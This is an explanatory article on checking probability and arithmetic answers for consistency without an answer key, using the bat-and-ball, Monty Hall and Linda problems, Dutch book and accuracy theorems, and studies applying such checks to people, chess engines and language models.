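# Probability and arithmetic checks that find intuitive errors without an answer key

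## Intuitive errors and how an answer can be checked without knowing the truth

A consistency check tests an answer without an answer key, by comparing it with the wording of the question, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and any other answers from the same person or system. Psychologists run such checks on people, and researchers now run them on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The checks catch some wrong answers but miss others. Two old puzzles illustrate this, because each has a very popular wrong answer, and only one of those answers looks wrong on inspection.

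In the bat-and-ball problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents. The question alone is enough to show that this is wrong, because if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.00, which is only 90 cents more.

The Monty Hall problem is named after the original host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A car is placed at random behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. He then offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining closed door. Most people say that switching gives the contestant a one-half chance of winning the car. The right answer is two thirds, but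 one half looks plausible because it lies between 0 and 1 and leaves the other half for the contestant's original door. Steve Selvin posed the problem in a letter to the *American Statistician* in 1975. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant told readers of *Parade* magazine in 1990 that the contestant should switch, about 10,000 of them wrote in, and most said she was wrong.

### Intuitive errors

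An intuitive error is a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly, feels right, and is given by many people. The answers 10 cents and one half are both examples. Wild guesses and slips of the pen are not intuitive errors, because they vary from person to person.

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) gives good evidence that such errors are a distinct kind. Frederick gave 3,428 people, most of them undergraduates, a three-question test that began with the bat-and-ball problem. The other two questions also have tempting wrong answers. One asks how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes (the tempting answer is 100 minutes). The other asks when a patch of lily pads covered half a lake, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake on day 48 (the tempting answer is day 24). On all three questions, the tempting answer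 was the most common wrong answer. People who solved the bat-and-ball problem had often thought of 10 cents first. Frederick found 10 cents crossed out next to 5 cents in the margins, but never 5 cents crossed out next to 10 cents.

He also asked respondents to guess what percentage of other people would solve the problem. Those who answered 10 cents guessed 92 percent and those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, so the people who got it wrong found it easier. Both guesses were far too high. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, a blog post that follows the later research, cites a meta-analysis of 118 studies in which 32 percent of participants solved it.

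The algebra is probably not the main obstacle, because Frederick's respondents did much better on a problem with the same structure, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. No answer to that problem comes to mind immediately, so people work it out. Daniel Kahneman and Frederick attributed the appeal of the wrong answer to how naturally $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents.

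### Labels and constraints

A label is a known correct answer used to mark a response. For the two puzzles, the labels are "5 cents" and "two thirds". A label-free check uses only the question's text, the responses given, and rules of logic and arithmetic that hold for every question.

The check tests whether answers satisfy a constraint, which is a relation that correct answers must satisfy. Some constraints come from general rules. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50 percent. The forecaster must then put Argentina's chance of surviving the group stage at 50 percent or more, because no team can win the tournament without doing so. This holds whether or not 50 percent was a sensible forecast.

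Other constraints come from the question's own text, such as the one-dollar difference in price between the bat and the ball. The text of this problem completely determines the price of the ball, but a person can check "10 cents" with one sentence of the problem and one subtraction, without learning or working out that the ball costs 5 cents. The text counts as a constraint and not as a label because the solver also had it, and a label is information that the solver did not have.

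The Monty Hall problem also gives constraints by specifying how the host behaves. Checking the answer "one half" against them is harder because it takes more than a single subtraction.

### The rules of probability

Most of the general constraints are rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the standard axioms: no probability is negative, the probability that some outcome occurs is 1, and if two events can't both happen, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities. The first four rules below follow from these axioms, and the last defines conditional probability. All the examples use one roll of a fair die.

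- Range: every probability lies between 0 and 1. A six has probability 1/6, and 1.2 is a wrong answer for any event at all.
- Complement: P(not A) = 1 − P(A). A six has probability 1/6, so anything other than a six has probability 5/6.
- Addition: if A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). A five or a six has probability 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. If A and B can both happen, the overlap has to come off once: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). An even number or a number above 3 has probability 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3.
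- Conjunction: P(A and B) is no larger than P(A) and no larger than P(B). An even number above 3 has probability 1/3, which is less than the 1/2 for an even number.
- Conditional probability: the probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is above 0. Given a number above 3, an even number has probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Whenever A happens, it happens either with B or without B, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the last term cannot be negative.

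A loaded die could change the fractions in these examples, but the new fractions would still follow the same rules. The rules can therefore constrain an answer even when nobody knows the true probabilities.

### Coherent sets of answers

A set of probability answers is coherent if at least one probability model could produce all of them. Here, a probability model assigns a probability to every possible outcome and follows the rules above.

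Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models about a stock's return the next day, measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation. They asked each question in a separate session so a model could not see its other answers. The incoherent set below is one they recorded. The coherent set changes only the last number.

| Event | Coherent set | Incoherent set |
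|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 up to 0 | 0.4000 | 0.4000 |
| Return from 0 up to 1 | 0.3833 | 0.3833 |
| Return from −1 up to 1 | 0.7833 | 0.8167 |

The first two events are mutually exclusive and together make up the third, so by the addition rule the third probability must be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833. A probability model can match the coherent set by giving the first two ranges their stated probabilities and spreading the remaining 0.2167 over returns outside −1 to 1. No model can match the incoherent set, because its third answer exceeds the sum of the other two by 0.0334. Either the third answer is too large or the other two are too small.

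Coherence is a property of a set of answers taken together. Any two of the three numbers in the incoherent set are coherent without the third, and a single number is coherent if it lies between 0 and 1 and the event could go either way. Whether a set passes therefore depends partly on how many related questions someone asked. Adding events never lowers Andrews and Sarkar's measure of incoherence. The answer "one half" to the Monty Hall problem passes when checked alone because it lies between 0 and 1.

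### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

Coherence is how well answers fit each other. It is easy to confuse with accuracy and calibration, which depend on what happens in the world. Accuracy is how well answers fit the facts. For probabilities, researchers often measure it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many different days, it rains on 30 percent of those days. *JevBench* (2026), a suite of coherence tests for models that output probabilities, points out that measuring accuracy or calibration requires correct answers, while testing coherence does not.

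Coherent answers can be wildly inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar imagine a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150 percent. This forecaster's answers agree with each other no matter how many questions anyone asks. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues more generally that a coherent system has some well-defined set of beliefs, but those beliefs could be terrible.

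Plain judgments can show the same gap between consistency and accuracy as probabilities. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. All the judgments satisfied the constraint that nobody may rank post A above post B and also B above A, but only 60 percent were correct, compared with 50 percent expected from random guessing.

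A forecaster can be calibrated and still know very little. If it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0 for a forecaster who is certain and right every day.

Calibrated answers can still be incoherent. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, gives an example with an event that happens in half of all cases. Asked whether the event will happen, a system answers 1 if it will and 0 if it won't. Asked whether the event will fail to happen, the system always answers 1/2. It is calibrated on both questions because its answers match the frequencies exactly. The two answers should sum to 1 in each case, but they sum to 1.5 when the event happens and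 0.5 when it doesn't. These violations cancel when averaged across cases. Kato proves that if every answer is calibrated, the averages of the answers must be coherent.

Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Kato reports that its documentation describes it as calibrated but advises users not to expect its answers to separate questions to satisfy arithmetic identities. In principle, the two statements are compatible. But *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Jev, when asked separately about each of three mutually exclusive labels, gave probabilities that summed to 1.14 on average, when they should sum to at most 1. The sum was above 1 on 159 of 160 items. Because the errors were in the same direction on nearly every item, they do not cancel out, so the result is evidence against Jev's calibration on those items as well as its coherence.

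In practice, more coherent models also tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar scored the incoherence of 15 models by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at each model's stated probabilities. The profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores, which measure accuracy, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The Brier scores are somewhat uncertain, because some of the models may have seen the relevant stock prices in training. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on a rule linking conditional and overall probabilities and found that persistent incoherence on an item signaled error. Neither finding makes coherence evidence that a particular answer is right, because a model can rank well on both measures and still give a coherent wrong answer.

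### Why anyone would check without labels

For many questions nobody has a trusted answer. According to Kato, this is because outcomes arrive weeks later or never, some questions have no single right answer, and people write new questions faster than they can build answer keys. Fluri and colleagues focus more on systems that outperform people, such as chess engines, whose evaluation of a single position no human player is good enough to grade. Human judges may also share the error they are supposed to catch. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on human labels can imitate human mistakes. If every annotator believed that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem cost 10 cents, the answer key would list 10 cents as correct, but subtracting the ball's price from the bat's would still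 show that the answer is wrong.

A researcher needs cases with known answers to measure how well a label-free check works. Intuitive puzzles are suitable because the researcher knows the right answer, can hide it from the check, and can then use it to see which errors the check caught. Canavan and colleagues use the same arrangement to test methods for getting correct answers out of language models without supervision. The methods receive no correct answers for the hard task, and the researchers use a held-back answer key only for scoring. A researcher using an intuitive puzzle also knows beforehand which wrong answer to expect, and that it will tempt many human judges too.

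## What a broken constraint proves and what it leaves open

A failed consistency check supports a short argument:

1. The correct answers satisfy the constraint.
2. The answers given do not.
3. Therefore at least one of the answers given is wrong.

The first premise follows from the definition of a constraint, and anyone can verify the second by looking at the answers. Some people would judge whether a probability is correct by comparing it with the frequency of the event in similar cases, others by comparing it with the outcome itself, counted as 1 or 0. The first premise holds either way, because frequencies and outcomes both obey the rules. On a wet day, for example, rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, and the two sum to 1.

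Suppose someone gives a 0.7 probability of rain tomorrow and, when asked separately, a 0.5 probability of no rain. The answers sum to 1.2, so at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which from the sum alone. If the correct probability of rain is 0.7, only the second answer is wrong, and if it is 0.5, only the first is. If it is 0.1, both are wrong, the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4.

Nothing follows from answers that pass, since coherent answers can still be wildly inaccurate.

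### The sure-loss theorem

The oldest argument against incoherent probabilities uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces it to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability". The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made it central. He equated a person's degree of belief in an event with the price at which they would take either side of a bet on it.

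On this view, someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 regards 70 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. By the same reasoning, 50 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. A bookmaker can sell this person both tickets:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two tickets | −$1.20 | −$1.20 |
| Payment from the rain ticket | +$1.00 | $0 |
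| Payment from the dry ticket | $0 | +$1.00 |
| Net result | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

The buyer loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If the two probabilities had summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them.

A similar set of bets works against the incoherent stock forecasts in the previous section, which put 0.4000 and 0.3833 on the two halves of a range and 0.8167 on the whole. The bookmaker sells a ticket on the whole range for 81.67 cents and buys tickets on the two halves for a total of 78.33 cents. Whatever the stock does, the payouts cancel out and the bookmaker keeps the difference of 3.34 cents.

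The sure-loss theorem generalizes these examples. If a set of prices breaks the axioms of probability, some combination of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets guarantees a loss.

Critics point out that the loss is only hypothetical. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek adds that the same prices also allow a sure gain, since the bets can be reversed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore concludes that the trouble with incoherence cannot be that it leads to losses. But Ramsey and de Finetti understood incoherence as a kind of inconsistency, and the bets expose one. The buyer values a pair of tickets at $1.20 even though the pair is certain to pay exactly $1. That is enough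 for a label-free check, because the bookmaker can calculate the 20-cent difference without knowing anything about the weather.

### The accuracy theorem

A second theorem reaches a similar conclusion without bets. For any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set has a lower total error in every possible case. De Finetti proved this for squared error, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce developed the idea into an argument based on accuracy alone. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved a general version in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

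For the rain forecasts, one such set is 0.6 and 0.4:

| Answers | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The error falls by 0.02 in both cases for a geometric reason. Each pair of answers can be plotted as a point, with the probability of rain on the horizontal axis and the probability of no rain on the vertical axis. The coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), where it rains, to (0, 1), where it doesn't. The nearest point on this line to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), and the step between them is perpendicular to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the step therefore reduces the squared distance to either end by the step's squared length, 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

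Mathematicians call this step a projection. With more answers, the coherent sets of answers form a convex shape whose corners are the possible outcomes. Predd and colleagues show that projecting an incoherent set onto this shape reduces its squared distance to every corner by at least the squared length of the step.

The theorem holds for any proper scoring rule, which is a continuous penalty that forecasters expect to minimize by reporting exactly what they believe. Squared error is one such rule. Absolute error is not, because a forecaster who believes 0.6 can lower the expected error from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65. The guaranteed improvement can disappear under absolute error. In the rain example, the total error is 0.8 before and after projection if it rains, and 1.2 before and after if it stays dry. Predd and colleagues assumed that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties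 for the separate answers, but *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) proves the result under much weaker conditions.

The other half of the theorem is that no alternative to a coherent set of answers does at least as well in every case. For example, changing 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain to 0.1 and 0.9 would help if it stayed dry and hurt if it rained. Arithmetic can therefore improve incoherent answers whatever happens, but choosing between two coherent sets requires knowledge of the world.

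### A minimum for the error

The distance from the original answers to the nearest coherent set is also a lower limit on how wrong those answers are. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) gives conditions under which the nearest coherent set is unique. Call the original answers x, the nearest coherent set c, and the unknown correct answers t. Since t is coherent and no coherent set is closer to x than c is, the distance from x to t is at least the distance from x to c, which anyone can calculate without an answer key. For the rain forecasts, the distance from x to c is √0.02, or about 0.14.

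Simple addition gives a minimum size for the largest error. Suppose two complementary answers sum to 1 + e, where e is positive. The correct answers sum to 1, so the errors sum to e, and at least one answer is too high by e/2 or more. At least one rain forecast is therefore off by 0.1 or more. Similarly, if n answers cover every possibility without overlapping and sum to 1 + e, at least one is too high by e/n or more. In the stock example, three answers have a total discrepancy of 0.0334, so at least one is off by at least 0.011.

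The actual error can be much larger than these lower limits. If the correct probability of rain is 0.1, the forecasts of 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain have a total error of about 0.72, roughly five times the calculated minimum. When answers are coherent, the calculated minimum is zero, however wrong they are.

### Which answer is wrong

Replacing incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set can make a right answer wrong. In the Linda problem, many people rate a woman as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Suppose someone gives 0.05 for bank teller and 0.30 for feminist bank teller, and the correct values are 0.05 and 0.02. The second probability cannot exceed the first, and the nearest pair that follows this rule is 0.175 and 0.175, which changes the correct 0.05 for bank teller to 0.175.

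| | Bank teller | Feminist bank teller | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.05 | 0.02 | |
| Original answer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.0784 |
| After projection | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.0397 |

The total error falls by about half, as expected from the theorem, but the first answer, which was exactly right, is now 0.125 too high. Projection splits the correction equally because squared distance gives both answers the same weight. Someone with reason to trust the first answer more could adjust it less, but that reason would have to come from outside the constraint.

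A third answer can help identify which of two conflicting answers is wrong. Suppose the same person gives 0.95 as the probability that Linda is not a bank teller. This agrees with 0.05 for bank teller but conflicts with 0.30 for feminist bank teller, because those two outcomes exclude each other and their probabilities sum to 1.25. Lowering the 0.30 would fix both conflicts, while keeping it would mean changing both of the other answers, which suggests that the 0.30 is wrong. This isn't proof, because the person may have worked out 0.95 by subtracting 0.05 from 1, in which case any error in the 0.05 carries over to the 0.95.

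### The power of a check

The coherent range of an answer is the set of values it can take without contradicting the other answers. A narrower range makes the check more powerful because it excludes more wrong answers.

| Answers already given | New question | Coherent range | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P(A) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Argentina wins the World Cup: 0.5 | Argentina survives the group stage | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
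| P(A) = 0.9, P(B) = 0.8 | P(A and B) | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 |
| P(A) = 0.05 | P(A and B) | 0 to 0.05 | 0.05 |
| P(A) = 0.7 | P(not A) | 0.3 only | 0 |

The lower limit of 0.7 in the third row comes from the addition rule. P(A or B) equals 0.9 + 0.8 − P(A and B) and can't exceed 1, so P(A and B) must be at least 0.7.

Many people make the same intuitive error and give the same wrong value. If their other answers also match, a check catches either all of them or none. If wrong answers were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, a check with a coherent range of width 0.1 would catch 90 percent of them. Even the strictest check, one whose range has zero width, can miss a common error. For example, someone who gives each remaining door in the Monty Hall problem a one-half chance passes the complement check, which has a range of zero width.

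The range also depends on the other answers being right. If someone wrongly puts the probability that Linda is a bank teller at 0.01 and correctly puts the probability that she is a feminist bank teller at 0.02, the second answer falls outside the range and the check flags a conflict.

More questions usually narrow the ranges, but testing a large set of answers for full coherence is hard. Twenty yes-or-no statements have up to 2²⁰ combinations of true and false, or about a million. The answers are coherent only if some assignment of probabilities to those combinations reproduces every answer. This general problem is called probabilistic satisfiability. When every answer is 1, it becomes the ordinary satisfiability problem of deciding whether a list of logical statements can all be true together. No known method solves all large cases of that problem quickly. In practice, researchers test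 a limited number of simple rules, and answers that pass them all may still be incoherent as a set.

### Testing models that outperform people

Fluri and colleagues were probably the first to turn this reasoning into a general framework for evaluating models that outperform people. Software engineers already used a related method, metamorphic testing, to check whether a logical relation holds across several runs of a program. Fluri and colleagues extended it to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge. The tester finds inputs whose correct outputs must satisfy a known relation, then looks for cases where the model's outputs violate it.

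Chess provided the clearest test of a system stronger than any human. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared the engine's rating of each with its ratings of the transformed versions. The ratings differed by more than 0.1 for 6.1 percent of positions and by more than 0.5 for 0.09 percent. A gap of more than 0.5 between ratings that should be equal means at least one is off by more than 0.25. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

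The researchers also asked the OpenAI language models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for the probabilities of 175 future events and of their opposites. Each pair should sum to 1, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 on 52.6 percent of pairs for GPT-3.5-turbo and 10.9 percent for GPT-4. The researchers could tell years before the events that at least one forecast in each of those pairs was off by more than 0.1. When they instructed GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, its failure rate on this check fell to 2.9 percent. But rewording a question then shifted its answer by more than 0.2 on 17.3 percent of questions, up from 12.5 percent.

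In a test of legal judgment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Fluri and colleagues caution that finding no violation does not mean there are no errors. Violations may also become so rare in stronger models that random testing misses them. In one chess test, an algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. The checks also do not account for forecasts that influence the events they predict, in which case several different forecasts may each come true if announced.

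### Noise and misread questions

Incoherent answers may result from noise, since people and language models can both answer the same question differently on different occasions. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its complement 0.5, at least one answer is wrong, whether or not noise caused the error. But the violation does not prove that the person's beliefs are incoherent, because they may believe 0.6 and 0.4 and report those values with random error.

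Misreading a question is more serious, because it undermines the first premise. In one pair of questions, Fluri and colleagues ask whether more than half of the US Senate will be women in 2035, and whether half or fewer will be. Someone who takes "in 2035" to mean "at some point in 2035" could expect both to happen, for example if a woman replaced a man mid-year. The two probabilities could then sum to more than 1 without either being wrong as that person understood the question.

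The best response is to repeat and reword the questions before counting a violation. Repetition reduces noise. If each answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, the sum of two single answers that should total 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so a sum of 1.2 could easily be chance. Averaging 16 answers to each question cuts the standard deviation of the sum to about 0.035, which would make a sum of 1.2 very hard to explain as noise. When the questions go to people, the repetitions have to be far enough apart that people don't just remember their earlier answers.

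Fluri and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their models. They asked the same question four times and compared how much the answers varied with how much they varied across different wordings. Randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the large violations.

Repeating a question does not help if the person misreads it the same way every time, so rewording matters too. But rewording may accidentally change which event the question is about. Fluri and colleagues checked their rewordings by hand and acknowledged that they might have missed some that changed the meaning.

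### Are less coherent people less accurate?

A broken constraint proves that a set of answers contains an error, but it does not show whether less coherent people are less accurate overall. Early studies found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (2023), Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to detect one and measured incoherence in a way that let opposite errors cancel out.

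They reanalyzed two experiments that Christopher Karvetski and colleagues published in 2013, in which 58 psychology undergraduates estimated the probability that statements on 60 topics were true. The statements on one topic were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that either Armstrong or Aldrin was. Thirty students went through all the other topics before returning to a related statement, and the other 28 judged related statements one after another.

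Collins and colleagues measured each student's incoherence on a topic as the distance from the student's answers to the nearest set that obeyed the addition rule. They replaced the original answers with that set, then simulated groups of up to 100 judges by drawing students at random, with repeats allowed. When they averaged each group's answers, they gave less weight to less coherent students. In the best case, this reduced the average error by 21.4 percent compared with weighting everyone equally. The original paper, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, reports an improvement of up to 30 percent over a simple average.

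The gains were larger when related questions were far apart. People who know that Armstrong was first on the moon will give probabilities of 1 for Armstrong, 0 for Aldrin and 1 for either, which are coherent even if they never think about the addition rule. To be coherent, people who are guessing would have to remember numbers they gave many questions earlier. Coherence on a topic therefore suggested knowledge of that topic. Weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics produced only small and inconsistent gains, so coherence was much less useful as a general trait. *Latent Coherence* found a similar link between coherence and knowledge in language models.

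Weighting by coherence also rewards some people who don't know the answers. Someone certain that Aldrin was first on the Moon is as coherent as someone certain that it was Armstrong. In a separate set of experiments by Collins and colleagues, four of the 2,858 participants answered 0.5 to every question. Their answers were coherent but off by about 0.25 on average, and the strictest weighting sometimes gave them a large influence on the result. The researchers suggest asking questions more than once, since people who know the answer should give it consistently.

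Another study found no advantage in weighting by coherence. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts statistical information about four tribes and asked for the probability that a detained man belonged to each. He had to belong to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should have summed to 1, but they summed to 1.54 on average in one group of analysts and 1.77 in the other. Replacing each analyst's answers with the nearest set that summed to 1 reduced the average error from 0.23 to 0.15. The same adjustment reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar proportion, from 0.33 to 0.21, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the analysts knew anything, though their adjusted answers were still more accurate than the adjusted random ones. When the analysts' answers were combined, an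 average that gave more weight to the more coherent analysts was slightly less accurate than an unweighted one.

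## The conjunction rule

By the conjunction rule, P(A and B) cannot be larger than the smaller of P(A) and P(B). It also cannot be smaller than P(A) + P(B) − 1, or than zero if that value is negative.

Suppose 50 people out of 100 own a cat and 60 own a dog. At most 50 own both, which happens if every cat owner also has a dog. At least 10 own both, because there are 50 cat owners and only 40 people without a dog. So if P(A) = 0.5 and P(B) = 0.6, the coherent range for P(A and B) is 0.1 to 0.5.

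Many wrong answers fall in that range. On a ten-sided die numbered 1 to 10, an even number has probability 0.5 and a number above 4 has probability 0.6. Only 6, 8 and 10 are both, so the conjunction has probability 0.3, but an answer of 0.45 also passes the check.

The lower limit rules out answers only when the two probabilities sum to more than 1. The upper limit always applies, and testing it doesn't require numbers, because anyone who ranks "A and B" as more probable than "A" has broken the rule.

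### The Linda problem

The best-known tests of the upper limit come from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). Participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged how probable various statements about her were, including that she is a bank teller and that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist.

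In the main version, they ranked these two statements along with six others. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to notice that one statement contained the other. When most did not, they tried simpler and more explicit versions:

| Task | Participants | Favored the conjunction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements: students with no statistics | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements: graduate and medical students with some statistics | 53 | 90% |
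| Rank eight statements: doctoral students in decision science | 32 | 85% |
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, for a $10 prize | 60 | 56% |
| Rate each statement: graduate students with several statistics courses | 64 | 36% |

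Tversky and Kahneman think people make this error because they judge probability by resemblance, a shortcut called the representativeness heuristic. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so adding feminism improves the match. They asked another 88 students how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, and 85 percent ranked "feminist bank teller" between "feminist" and "bank teller". Average rankings by resemblance and by probability had a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the rule.

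Even seeing the correct argument did not persuade most people. Tversky and Kahneman showed 58 students two arguments, one that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The second argument was more convincing to 65 percent of them.

The researchers also ran indirect tests, in which one group judged the conjunction and another judged its parts. Students who had not studied statistics gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4, where 1 is the most probable. The averages were the same when one group ranked both statements.

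### Doctors, forecasters and dice

Experts in the subject made the error too. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 internists to rank possible symptoms by probability in cases such as a patient with a blood clot in the lung. Partial paralysis is very unusual with such a clot, while shortness of breath is typical. The doctors tended to rank the two symptoms together as more probable than partial paralysis. Across five cases, the share who made this error ranged from 73 to 100 percent and averaged 91 percent.

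In July 1982, the researchers tested 115 forecasters, most of them professional analysts, at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

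Each forecaster answered only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves, but the check still works on the averages. If everyone's probabilities obeyed the conjunction rule, the average for the conjunction could not be higher than the average for the suspension in the same population. If it is higher by more than chance would explain, some of the estimates were wrong.

Another experiment used a die with four green faces and two red ones. Students chose a sequence of colors that would win $25 if it appeared on consecutive rolls within 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one appearing too. About half of the 260 students played for real money, and 65 percent of them chose the longer sequence, as did 62 percent of the students who made a hypothetical choice. The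 longer sequence has a larger share of green, so it looks more like what the die should produce.

Fewer people broke the conjunction rule when they were asked for counts instead of percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second estimate was higher for 65 percent of the students. When a new group of 117 was asked "how many of the 100 participants" fit each description, only 25 percent made the error. The error rate fell to 11 percent in a group of 360 who also estimated how many of the men were over 55 before estimating the conjunction.

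### Did people misread the question?

The main objection is that many of these answers are right for the question people thought they were asked. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may assume that the first means a bank teller who is not a feminist. This is a sensible assumption, since people in conversation rarely offer a choice between a group and part of the same group. The two descriptions then exclude each other, so the conjunction rule no longer applies to them. Someone who gives 0.04 to feminist bank teller and 0.01 to non-feminist bank teller is coherent, and the order is reasonable given what we know about Linda.

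People may also read "probable" as something like "plausible". In *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) base this argument on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect what a speaker tells them to be relevant. If the question were about mathematical probability, the description of Linda would be irrelevant, because the answer would follow from the word "and". A cooperative listener therefore looks for a meaning that makes the description relevant.

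To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 rule-breakers gave no mathematical explanation.

But the most common explanation was "possibility", which doesn't justify the answer, because if it is possible for Linda to be a feminist bank teller, it is possible for her to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman point out that the conjunction rule also holds in formal theories of possibility. The objection is stronger for "plausible", which 8 of the 18 students picked from a list of meanings, because extra details can make a story more believable.

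Hertwig and Gigerenzer also changed the wording. They described 200 women like Linda and asked one group how many were bank tellers, how many were feminists and how many were both. Only 3 of 23 participants broke the rule. Another group read about the same 200 women, learned that Linda had been drawn from them at random, and estimated probabilities for her. Of these 24 participants, 16 broke the rule. When a "how many" version left out the number 200, still only 4 of 25 broke the rule, so stating the size of the group probably wasn't what helped. The word "probability" seems to matter a lot, although the question "how many?" may also help people picture one group inside another.

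### Replies to the objection

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's own tests make misreading a less likely explanation. They told the doctors that a patient could have more than one of the listed symptoms, then asked what the doctors had assumed. Sixty of 62 said they had read a symptom as one of those the patient had, not as the only one. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each group of forecasters saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the statement about a suspension to mean a suspension without an invasion.

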